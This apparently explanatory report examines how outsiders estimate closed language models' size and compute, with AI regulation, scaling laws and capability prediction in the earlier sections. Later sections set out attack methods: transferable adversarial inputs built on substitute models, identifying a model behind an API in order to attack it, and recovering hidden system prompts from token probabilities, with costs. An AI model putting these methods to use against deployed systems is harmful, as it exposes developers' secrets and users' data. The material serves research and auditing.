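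For GPT-6 Astra, public information is enough to argue the opposite. If the model processed each of its more than 10 trillion training tokens at least once, 167 billion active parameters would put its training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, before counting reinforcement learning. The same conclusion seems to follow from the number of chips, without any assumption about the model's size.

The parameter count also matters directly under the AI Act. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, and the number of parameters is the first of seven criteria it must consider. The others include the size of the dataset, training compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act doesn't set a parameter threshold or specify whether it means total or active parameters. A leaked parameter count could therefore support a case for designation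 but wouldn't be enough to decide it.

According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the state's original text from December 2025 covered smaller models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definition that Davis Wright Tremaine gives refers only to the 10²⁶ threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also replaced compute with revenue as the test for which companies count as large developers and have additional duties. An outsider needs the company's accounts to apply that test, rather than its model's architecture.

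The EU threshold may be too low to single out the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite calls from experts and governments. Bertuzzi had reported in 2025 that France and Germany were pushing for a higher figure. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will also exceed the 10²⁶ threshold by 2030. Estimating a model's compute matters less for the law when the model is far above a threshold, so the difficult cases are smaller models trained on unusually large amounts of data.

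### What developers tell regulators

The EU can get compute figures from developers instead of relying on outside estimates. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold, which can be before training begins. The Commission asks for the compute to two significant figures and how the developer estimated it. The developer can use either method, as long as it believes the figure is accurate to within 30%. By comparison, even the best of Epoch AI's three ratings allows an error of a factor of 3.

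Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes the model's architecture, parameter count, training compute and training time, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. A developer whose model passes the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission strongly advises developers who do this to submit any information relevant to the model's capabilities, including its architecture, size and number of training examples. Officials must keep trade secrets in these documents confidential, so other outsiders don't benefit.

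Businesses that build on a model may have a better claim to the information. The text in Osborne Clarke requires developers to provide a description of the model, including "the architecture and number of parameters", to companies that integrate it into their own products. The same article protects trade secrets, so a developer could try to give a vague answer. If regulators enforced the requirement strictly, many customers could learn a closed model's size by asking.

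The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If a model were listed because it passed the threshold, the public would learn that its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but not how much more.

Outside estimates could still help regulators notice a model that a developer should have reported. The Commission can designate such a model itself, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to one. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An estimate that is off by a factor of 3 could prompt regulators to ask for the developer's own figures if it put the model well above the threshold.

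## From size and compute to capability

Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, and an outsider could use a leaked parameter count the same way. Both uses rely on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size and training data to how well it predicts text.

### What a scaling law predicts

During training, a model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The toy model gave *mat* 67% and *dog* 9%, so the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.4, if the next token is *mat*, and about 2.4 if it is *dog*.

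The most common formula, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small-Scale Experiments*, gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

Researchers fit the constants to a series of training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. If a developer splits its compute C optimally between parameters and data, the loss above E is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). If a and b are both 0.3, ten times the compute would cut the loss above E by about 29%.

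A scaling law's constants hold only for one training recipe. In experiments on models with 4 to 34 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate law. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, but the training data still matter. *LLMs on the Line*, a 2025 paper, found that training data are the main factor in how a model's loss on one set of texts translates into its loss on another. Two models with the same loss can therefore be expected to have the same abilities only if they learned from the same data. An outsider doesn't know a closed model's data, so can't safely borrow constants from another developer's models.

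Predicting a particular ability from average loss adds more uncertainty. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Small differences in method could also change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean trend in one study but not in another that used fewer answer choices.

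Developers of closed models can make better forecasts than outsiders because only they have the training records. The neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a model's accuracy earlier in training and its loss on individual tokens to predict its accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), adding design details to size and token count improved predictions of task scores by 3% to 28% across 92 open-weight models.

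### Equal size, unequal scores

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model with 1.6 trillion parameters, can answer with or without reasoning first, and its weights and training compute are the same either way. Reasoning raised its score on Li's test of obscure facts by 17 points overall, and from 16.5% to 46.4% on the sixth of the seven levels.

Scores also differ between models of the same size from different years. Li took developers' published scores for open-weight models and estimated how much they rose per month at a fixed size. For two models of equal size, one from mid-2025 and one from mid-2026, his estimates imply these average gains:

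| Test | Subject | Gain over a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 24 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 10 points |
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 7 points |
| Li's test | Obscure facts | 1 point |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.4 points |

Part of the gain on GPQA Diamond probably comes from newer models reasoning at length before they answer, rather than from better use of each parameter.

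Training compute doesn't fully determine a model's capability either. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 non-reasoning models released between late 2022 and March 2025. They converted each score y, adjusted for guessing, to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), and estimated how it depended on compute, release period and developer. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among major developers.

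Ten times the compute added 0.79 to a model's log-odds. But even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. That gap adds 0.79 × log₁₀(41), or about 1.27, to the log-odds. Near the middle of the scale, two such models with identical compute would score about 35% and 65%.

### The Densing Law

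Researchers have tried to measure how quickly developers are getting more ability out of each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores the same as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

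To find effective sizes, Xiao and colleagues trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the answers to test questions. Most models this small score no better than chance, so the researchers used larger models to fit a curve relating loss to score. They could then convert any other model's score to a loss, and that loss to the size of a reference model that would reach it when trained on a trillion tokens.

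They applied this to 29 open-weight models that had not yet gone through post-training, using five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density at each date followed the line

ln(density) = 0.0073 × days + constant

which means that density doubled about every 95 days. The preprint's headline figure is 3.3 months. The later journal version covers 51 models released from February 2023 to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a model could match the best model of a year earlier with about a eleventh of its parameters.

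Density measures ability per parameter, not per unit of compute, so developers can raise it by training small models for longer. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase to more and better data. Llama 1, with a density below 0.1, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Holding compute constant, Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over roughly 20 months. The Densing Law would give an increase in density of about 50-fold over the same period, but the comparison is loose because the law tracks only the best model at each date.

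The 3.5-month figure also depends on the choice of tests and reference models. The researchers' own MiniCPM models have some of the highest densities, and they trained the reference models on MiniCPM data. They acknowledge that some developers tune models for benchmarks, which would inflate density. Still, the broad trend fits the gains on reasoning tests in the table above.

### Why obscure facts are different

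Li checked whether models were also storing more facts per parameter. He used 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

In his data, doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points. If ability per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size should rise by 1.3 points a month, or about 42 points over the whole period. He found that they rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), or about 4 points in total.

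That interval includes zero, so Li detected no improvement, but a slow one is still possible. A rise of 0.33 points a month would mean that recall per parameter doubles about every 14 months. A doubling time of 3.5 months is far outside the interval.

His explanation is that better training can fit reasoning and language skills into fewer weights, but not stored facts. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found support for this distinction in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. Within a budget, the best model for knowledge questions was larger and trained on less data than the best model for programming. The difference remained when they compared the two skills at equal shares of relevant training data.

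Li's result shows that the Densing Law doesn't extend to memory for obscure facts. His claim that it falsifies the law goes too far, because Xiao and colleagues didn't test such facts and they tracked the best models rather than the average.

The critique of Li's first version barely weakens this finding. The independent reanalysis that found the scoring error also refitted the trend with and without the rounding, and with separate baselines for each developer. In every fit, the change stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. The trend also uses only models of known size, so it doesn't depend on extrapolating to larger closed ones. Refusals are a more serious concern, because if newer open-weight models decline to answer more often, as newer Claude models do, the trend could understate real improvement.

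Size is therefore most useful for predicting how many moderately obscure facts a model can recall. On the fourth level of Li's test, a model with ten times the parameters scores about 30 points higher, compared with 7 on the easiest level and 2 on the hardest. Even so, Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, scores like a model with 18 billion, and Nvidia's Nemotron-70B scores like one with 490 billion.

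Size is a poor guide to ability in reasoning, mathematics and programming unless the outsider also knows when and how the developer trained the model. Size also doesn't predict how a model behaves when it doesn't know an answer. On the three hardest levels, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer rather than refusing in 98% to 99% of such cases, compared with 3% to 4% for the small GPT-5 models.

### Estimating ability or testing it

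Suppose an outsider knows a model's developer, release period and exact training compute, and the regression by Mertens and colleagues predicts an MMLU-Pro score of 50%. Individual models differ, so only four-fifths of such models would score between about 35% and 65%. If the outsider had only an estimate of the compute, which could be off by a factor of 3 either way, that error alone could move the prediction to anywhere between 41% and 59%, so learning the exact compute would remove only the smaller of the two uncertainties.

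An outsider with access to the model could run MMLU-Pro on it. The test has about 12,000 questions, so chance would shift the score by only about a point. A customer can also test the model on the work they want it to do, which no scaling law covers. For a released model, knowing its size adds very little to these test results.

Knowing a model's size can occasionally help explain a test result. If an outsider knew that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 were the same size, it would seem even more likely that Sonnet 4 scored lower on Li's test because of its refusals.

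### Unreleased models

Outsiders can't test a model that its developer hasn't released, so estimating its capability from compute may be the best they can do. Because they also can't measure its width through an API, they would have to base the estimate on a leak, a disclosure or a count of the chips used.

If a model scores 50% and its developer trains a successor with ten times the compute, the slope for all 809 models predicts that the successor will score 69%. The slope for larger models from major developers is only 0.47 per tenfold increase, which gives 62%. Both figures suggest a clear improvement on a broad test, but they don't show whether the new model will have a particular skill.

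A forecast based on compute can be too high, as it would have been for GPT-4.5. The model scored 84.6% with an estimated 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Mertens and colleagues found that it used its compute less efficiently, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's. Without that difference, their regression would have predicted a score of about 95%.

### Separating scale from method

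A disclosed size would be more useful to someone trying to explain why models improve. Mertens and colleagues divided the rise in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 as follows:

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Differences between individual models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

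The researchers conclude that compute drives progress at the frontier, but their compute figures for large closed models come from LifeArchitect, the table that also gave the 3-trillion-parameter estimate for Grok. If GPT-4.5 had actually used a tenth of the estimated compute, then at the same slope compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, the last component would be −0.5 instead of −1.3, and GPT-4.5 would no longer look especially inefficient. The main conclusion seems safer, because it held when they left out every model with a LifeArchitect estimate.

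Width alone wouldn't be enough to correct such a figure, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. Recall is a rough substitute. GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72% on Li's test without reasoning, and GPT-5.5 scored 83%. Li takes this as a sign that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 substantially larger. That is plausible, but a change in how often the model guesses could also raise the score.

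### Serving costs and stolen weights

The cost of generating text depends mainly on active parameters, which an outsider can roughly estimate from width and depth. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could generate about 1,500 tokens a second, which at $3 an hour comes to $0.56 per million tokens. Real costs are probably higher, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Doubling the active parameters would double the estimate, but a wrong guess about the percentage of peak speed could change it by just as much. Customers can look up the price, so the cost mostly interests rivals and investors.

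The hardware needed to run stolen weights depends on the total parameter count. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte, which fits on eight H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Li's interval for GPT-5.5, from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters, would need about 11 to 107 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that is $33 to $321 an hour, which many companies and almost any government could afford. A more exact parameter count would hardly change who could run the model. It would matter more for a small model that might fit on a home computer, though a thief would learn the size of either from the stolen files.

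### What a competitor learns

A competitor that knows a rival's model is small learns that a model of that size can perform that well. For instance, if gpt-3.5-turbo really had about 7 billion active parameters, other companies could have learned from this that they could offer something similar cheaply, but not how to do it. The 41-fold differences in efficiency between models from the same developer suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the data and training methods, which a competitor can't infer from the width.

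Competitors can also infer a good deal from public information. In 2024 Erdil inferred from prices and speeds that leading developers had moved to smaller models, and he suggested why. He argued that cheap generation had become more valuable because demand had surged after GPT-4's release and reasoning models had to generate many more tokens per answer. Knowing GPT-4o's exact size would have made his argument more precise, but even if the model was twice as large as he estimated, it was still only a quarter of the size he assumed for GPT-4.

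Published sizes and scaling advice have influenced competitors before, not always to their benefit. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended increasing parameters much faster than data, and the company disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues attribute Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, to the trend towards larger models that followed. The Chinchilla study then found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues note that, by that standard, GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM were all trained on too little data for their size.

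## Choosing a substitute model for adversarial attacks

Even without a closed model's weights, attackers can prepare a misleading input on a substitute model they control and then try it on the closed one. This should work better the more alike the two models are, so knowing the closed model's width and depth could help an attacker choose the substitute.

### How an input made for one model can mislead another

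An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have studied such inputs most in image classifiers, which label each picture, for example as "cat". An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants.

A toy target classifier takes two brightness values, a and b, and labels a picture "cat" if 3a + b is above 10. A picture with a = 3 and b = 2 scores 11, so the label is "cat". An attacker who doesn't know these weights practises on a substitute that labels a picture "cat" if 2a + b is above 7. The same picture scores 8 on the substitute. Since a has the larger weight in the substitute, the attacker lowers a by 0.5. The substitute's score drops to 7 and the target's to 9.5, so the attack transfers to the target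 and neither model labels the picture "cat" any more.

With a different substitute, which labels a picture "cat" when a + 3b is above 8, the attacker would lower b by 0.5 instead. That fools the substitute, whose score drops from 9 to 7.5, but the target still scores the picture 10.5 and labels it "cat". All three classifiers have the same shape, with two weights and a threshold. They differ in their decision boundaries, the lines that separate pictures they label "cat" from the rest.

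In *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) likewise conclude that transfer depends on how similar the two models' decision boundaries are. They add that an attacker who can query the target can use its answers to improve the attack. Any API customer can query the target, so an attacker without the leaked architecture doesn't have to rely only on a guess about it.

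### Two tests on image classifiers

Two older studies measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target's architecture. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) ran untargeted attacks on 19 ready-made classifiers from five architecture families, which are general designs, such as ResNet, that come in several sizes. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) ran targeted attacks on one classifier (ResNet18) and used four substitute models at once to prepare each input.

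| Study | Substitutes or knowledge used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, untargeted | One substitute from each family | 82.2% |
| | Substitutes from the inferred family | 85.7% |
| | Substitutes from the true family | 86.2% |
| | The target's own weights | 100% |
| Hu and colleagues, targeted | Substitutes from other families | 14.6% to 25.5% |
| | Other ResNets | 43% |
| | Substitutes with the extracted architecture | 75.9% |

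The untargeted test used 100 images and counted an attack as successful if the classifier mislabeled the image. The classifiers mislabeled 28% to 38% of the images before any attack. Knowing the classifier's family raised the success rate by 4 percentage points, and having its weights raised it by another 13.8, so knowing the family closed less than a quarter of the gap between no knowledge and full access. With only 100 images, chance could account for part of the 4-point difference.

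The attacker could learn the model's family without a leak. Oh and colleagues trained a program to infer it from a classifier's answers to 100 ordinary images, and it was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Attacks that used the true family succeeded only half a percentage point more often than attacks that used the inferred one.

From simulated traffic between a device's processor and memory, Hu and colleagues reconstructed the type, order, connections and approximate dimensions of ResNet18's layers, which is far more detail than a width and a depth. They assumed that the attacker has physical access to the device running the model and can watch this traffic, which a customer of a remote API can't do.

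### Why the gains differ

Part of the difference comes from the type of attack. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested both types on the same five classifiers. With one substitute, untargeted attacks fooled the other classifiers 61% to 95% of the time, while targeted attacks produced the chosen label at most 4% of the time. With four substitutes, the rates rose to at least 94% for untargeted attacks and 11% to 46% for targeted ones. An untargeted attack often works even with a poorly matched substitute, so a better match can't raise the success rate much.

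The two studies also used different baselines for judging the informed attacker. The uninformed attacker in the untargeted test used one substitute from every family, so one always came from the target's family. In the targeted test, the sets from other families contained no ResNet, which makes knowing the family look more valuable. Hu and colleagues also drew sets of four substitutes at random for one pair of labels. These sets averaged 17%, the best reached 34%, and every set above 20% included a ResNet. An attacker who knows nothing about the target can still include a model of each popular design.

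The value of knowing the family also varied by family. In the untargeted test, this knowledge raised the success rate from 75% to 87% for ResNets and from 80% to 90% for DenseNets. For SqueezeNets the rate fell from 70% to 64%, probably because the collection had only two, leaving one to practise on.

Liu and colleagues found that substitutes from the target's own family were not always better. Untargeted adversarial images made on VGG-16, from a different family, fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, compared with 82% and 79% for images made on two other ResNets. In targeted attacks using four substitutes, the success rates were 38% to 46% against the three ResNets, each of which had two other ResNets among the substitutes. The rates were 24% against VGG-16 and 11% against GoogLeNet, which had no relatives among the substitutes. These results fit the 43% in the later study and suggest that family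 matters mainly when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer.

The jump from 43% to 75.9% is the largest gain from architecture in either study and the hardest to interpret. Hu and colleagues trained their own substitutes with the extracted architecture but described the training only briefly. They mention that attackers normally build a substitute by querying the target. If they trained theirs this way and compared them with standard models, some of the 33 points came from imitating the target's answers rather than from knowing its architecture. The result also covers only one target.

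### From image classifiers to language models

Almost all closed language models are transformers, so an attacker already knows the closest equivalent to a model's family. A leak would add the width and depth, but neither study tested those two figures alone. Oh and colleagues came closest in a separate experiment on small classifiers of handwritten digits. Their program inferred the number of convolutional layers correctly 67% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the rough parameter count 42% of the time, against 12.5%. They didn't test whether either figure helped an attack. Among their 19 larger classifiers, layer and parameter counts varied widely within families and overlapped between them, so these figures would have been a poor guide to the family.

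Training data are a bigger problem for the comparison. The ready-made classifiers in these experiments had all been trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and used the same thousand labels. Models trained on similar data tend to have similar decision boundaries, even when their designs differ. Companies train closed language models on private text and then use their own methods to teach them what to refuse. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and A.X K2 have the same width and depth, but three different developers trained them, and those two numbers don't show whether the models respond alike to an unusual prompt.

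A substitute model can match the target's width and depth exactly and still be useless. An extreme example is an untrained model with the same dimensions, which would produce gibberish because its weights are random.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that knowing a model's last layer might help later attacks. To test whether knowing the width and depth helps, someone could attack an open-weight model using two groups of substitutes, one with the same dimensions but different training data and the other with different dimensions but similar data. Attacks developed on the second group would probably work better. The image studies can't settle the question because they varied the architecture and kept the data largely the same.

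### When the closed service runs an open-weight model

An attacker gains much more by discovering that a closed service runs an open-weight model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) points out that the attacker can then download a copy and work with the actual weights. For the image classifiers, having the weights raised the attack success rate from 86.2% to 100%. Identifying a closed model behind an application is also useful, because the attacker can practise on the model developer's API rather than the application.

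Some closed services run on open-weight models. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer worked this out within hours by inspecting Cursor's API traffic, which contained the model's name in plain text. Knowing only the model's width, 7,168, would have left DeepSeek-V3 and A.X K2 as candidates too, because they have the same width.

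Composer 2 started from the open weights of Kimi K2.5, but the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base. The shared starting weights still likely make Kimi K2.5 a better substitute than an unrelated model of the same width. How much better depends on how far Cursor's training changed the behaviour the attacker cares about.

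### Why the output subspace identifies a model

Many models share the same width, so measuring it can only rule candidates out. If a service claims to run DeepSeek-V3 but its model has a width of 4,096, it is running a different model.

The output subspace, which an outsider can reconstruct from enough full sets of token scores, is far more specific. In a toy language model with three tokens and a width of 2, the subspace is a plane. Two such planes share a line, so an occasional output would fit both models. A real model's scores lie in a space of perhaps 100,000 dimensions, and its subspace has about 4,000. Two unrelated subspaces of that size have practically nothing in common.

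Even the order of the tokens can identify a model. In the toy model with five tokens, the score for *cat* is always the average of the scores for *mat* and *hat*, so *cat* can never rank above both. A single ranking that puts it there rules out the toy model as the source. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found that a random model with seven tokens and a width of 3 could produce only 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings.

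They then took 100 rankings from one checkpoint of Pythia-70m and tested whether other models could have produced them. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of the full rankings. They also compared Olmo 3 8B with its further-trained Instruct version, which has the same width of 4,096. The order of the first 2,481 tokens in a ranking from the original was enough to rule out the Instruct version. That is a small part of the 100,352-token vocabulary, but far more than the 20 tokens for which OpenAI's API returns logprobs.

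This precision is a drawback for an attacker who is looking for a model related to the target. If a company retrains all of an open-weight model's weights, the subspace changes and no longer matches exactly. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a provider could avoid detection by fine-tuning a model slightly. But if the company leaves the last-layer matrix unchanged, the subspace still identifies the base model.

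The later ranking tests can also indicate how closely two models are related. For a random model with the same width as Pythia-70m, a ranking of fewer than 100 tokens was enough to show a conflict. Models with more similar training required longer rankings. An attacker could use this to look for related models, but only through an API that returns long rankings.

### Identifying a model from its text

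Attackers can often identify a model without seeing any scores. LLMmap, a program by Pasquini and colleagues, sends up to eight carefully chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. It identified the correct version out of 42 more than 95% of the time, even when the application added hidden instructions or changed the sampling settings. It could also distinguish two versions of Phi-3-medium that differ in how much text they can process at once.

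Asking a model for its name doesn't reliably identify it. In tests, Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. Wrong answers can still help identify a model, because different models tend to make up different ones.

LLMmap needs eight questions, far fewer than the billions of calls NightVision needed to estimate a width. Its accuracy applies to models already on its list, so a new or heavily retrained model needs its own entry. Pasquini and colleagues also built a version that can add models without being retrained, by storing a numerical summary of each model's replies.

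### Checking what a provider is serving

Customers and auditors have good reason to use these methods themselves. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. LLMmap identified 11 of the 24 as a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their replies were unusually far from the official ones.

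To check the method, the researchers set up six services of their own, three of which secretly ran a different model. LLMmap was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution, was right 88.33% of the time and missed 18.67% of the swaps. If the 3% false alarm rate also held for the resellers, fewer than one of the 24 offerings would have failed by mistake on average.

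Of the 11 failures, seven matched another model from the same developer and only four matched another company's model. Among the seven, one offering sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the four, two offerings sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but scored within 8 percentage points of the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A 9-billion-parameter model would be very unlikely to score that well, so this match is doubtful. The two offerings' replies did differ from the official model's in the equality tests, so something had probably changed. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence rather than proof.

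A service can also run the right model badly. All three resellers passed the identity check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical questions was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 84% on the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. Neither the width nor the output subspace would reveal this change, because the weights could be the same.

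Auditors who have an authentic copy of the model can make a closer comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service's text with the output of a copy on the auditor's own computer. The test can detect when the provider has replaced the model, fine-tuned it or compressed it to lower numerical precision. For a closed model, only the developer, or someone the developer trusts with a copy, could run the test.

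A provider might also swap the model for only some requests. If it swaps one request in ten, there is a 43% chance that none of eight test questions reaches the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore looks for individual replies that would be unusual for the advertised model. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the replies, whereas a partial swap produces a few that stand out. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists Li's test of obscure facts among the other ways to identify a model. The test can help detect a swap because a cheaper replacement usually knows less.

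The geometric signatures could give stronger evidence if providers cooperated. A dishonest service can imitate another model's output subspace by collecting that model's scores and adjusting its own to fit. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) did this with outputs from four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, and could still identify the source of each output from the ellipsoid on which a model's scores lie. To forge the ellipsoid too, a service would have to calculate it, and the time needed grows with the sixth power of the model's width. They calculated it for a model with a width of 64, but at a width of 4,096 the calculation would take about 69 billion times as long.

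Under one proposal, a developer would share its model's ellipsoid with a trusted auditor, who could then check whether an output came from the model without seeing the prompt or the rest of the weights. The 2026 ranking method could similarly test a file said to contain a closed model's leaked weights. If the weights can't produce the rankings that the official API returns, they aren't the weights behind that API. Thieves could use the same check to confirm they had the real model.

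These signatures require long lists of scores or rankings, which few APIs now return, so most audits have to rely on text. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work that found text-based tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. Its own experiments showed that the setup behind an API can keep changing while the provider considers the model the same. A test designed to distinguish GPT-5.5 from a Claude model will usually miss such changes.

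## Recovering hidden prompts at lower cost

Companies that build products on a language model usually put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's text. The customer sees the replies but not the instructions, which may include trade secrets or private data. Prompt inversion means reconstructing a hidden prompt from a model's output. One form uses token probabilities, and the model's width determines how many of them an attacker has to collect.

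### How probabilities reveal a prompt

A model's probabilities for the next token depend on all the text before it. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts. The probabilities still differed slightly many words later, mostly for tokens the model was very unlikely to pick.

They then fed about 2.3 million known prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, recorded its probabilities for the first token of each reply, and trained a small model, the inverter, to produce the prompt from those probabilities. The inverter recovered 23% of new prompts exactly. A similar inverter given only the text of the replies recovered none exactly.

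Morris and colleagues got nearly identical results when they inverted GPT-2 models of different sizes, so a leaked parameter count wouldn't help an attacker much in predicting whether inversion would work. The main obstacle was the cost of collecting a probability for every token in the vocabulary through an API that returns only a few at a time.

### Why a few thousand scores are enough

In the toy model with a width of 2 and five tokens, the score for *mat* is always the score for *cat* plus the score for *dog*, *hat* is *cat* minus *dog*, and *rug* is twice *cat*. An attacker who knows these relations and sees scores of 2 for *cat* and 1 for *dog* can work out that *mat* scores 3, *hat* 1 and *rug* 4. In a real model of width d, d well-chosen scores determine the rest. If the API returns logprobs, the attacker needs one more to correct for the shift between logprobs and logits.

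The attacker first has to learn the relations between scores, which are the output subspace. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000, a width of 4,096 and an API that returns five logprobs per call. Recovering a full output takes 20,000 calls without the subspace and about 800 with it. Learning the subspace takes 4,096 full outputs, or 82 million calls, which they priced at $410. At that rate, $5 per million calls, each later output costs less than half a cent instead of 10 cents.

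The attacker therefore needs about 4,300 further outputs before the savings cover the one-off cost, although several attackers could share one subspace. Allowing for small random differences in the scores from OpenAI's API raised the one-off cost to $2,724.

### Reading more of the reply

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) avoids the one-off cost. In the toy model, the scores for *cat* and *dog* already contain everything the other three scores could reveal about the prompt, so the attacker doesn't need to supply those three to the inverter. For gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the number of logprobs needed per output from 100,277 to about 4,600, based on the width measured by Finlayson and colleagues.

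With the same number of logprobs, an attacker can cover 21 tokens of the reply instead of one. This helps because chat models tend to paraphrase the prompt in their replies, so clues to the prompt's later words may not appear until well into the reply.

Nazir and colleagues tested this on open-weight models they ran themselves. The table shows how many prompts each method recovered exactly. The first column of results covers prompts similar to the inverter's training data, and the other two cover unfamiliar kinds of prompt. "Steps" are the reply tokens for which the inverter saw scores.

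| Target and method | Similar prompts | Coding requests | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, all scores, 1 step | 17.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, compressed scores, 1 step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
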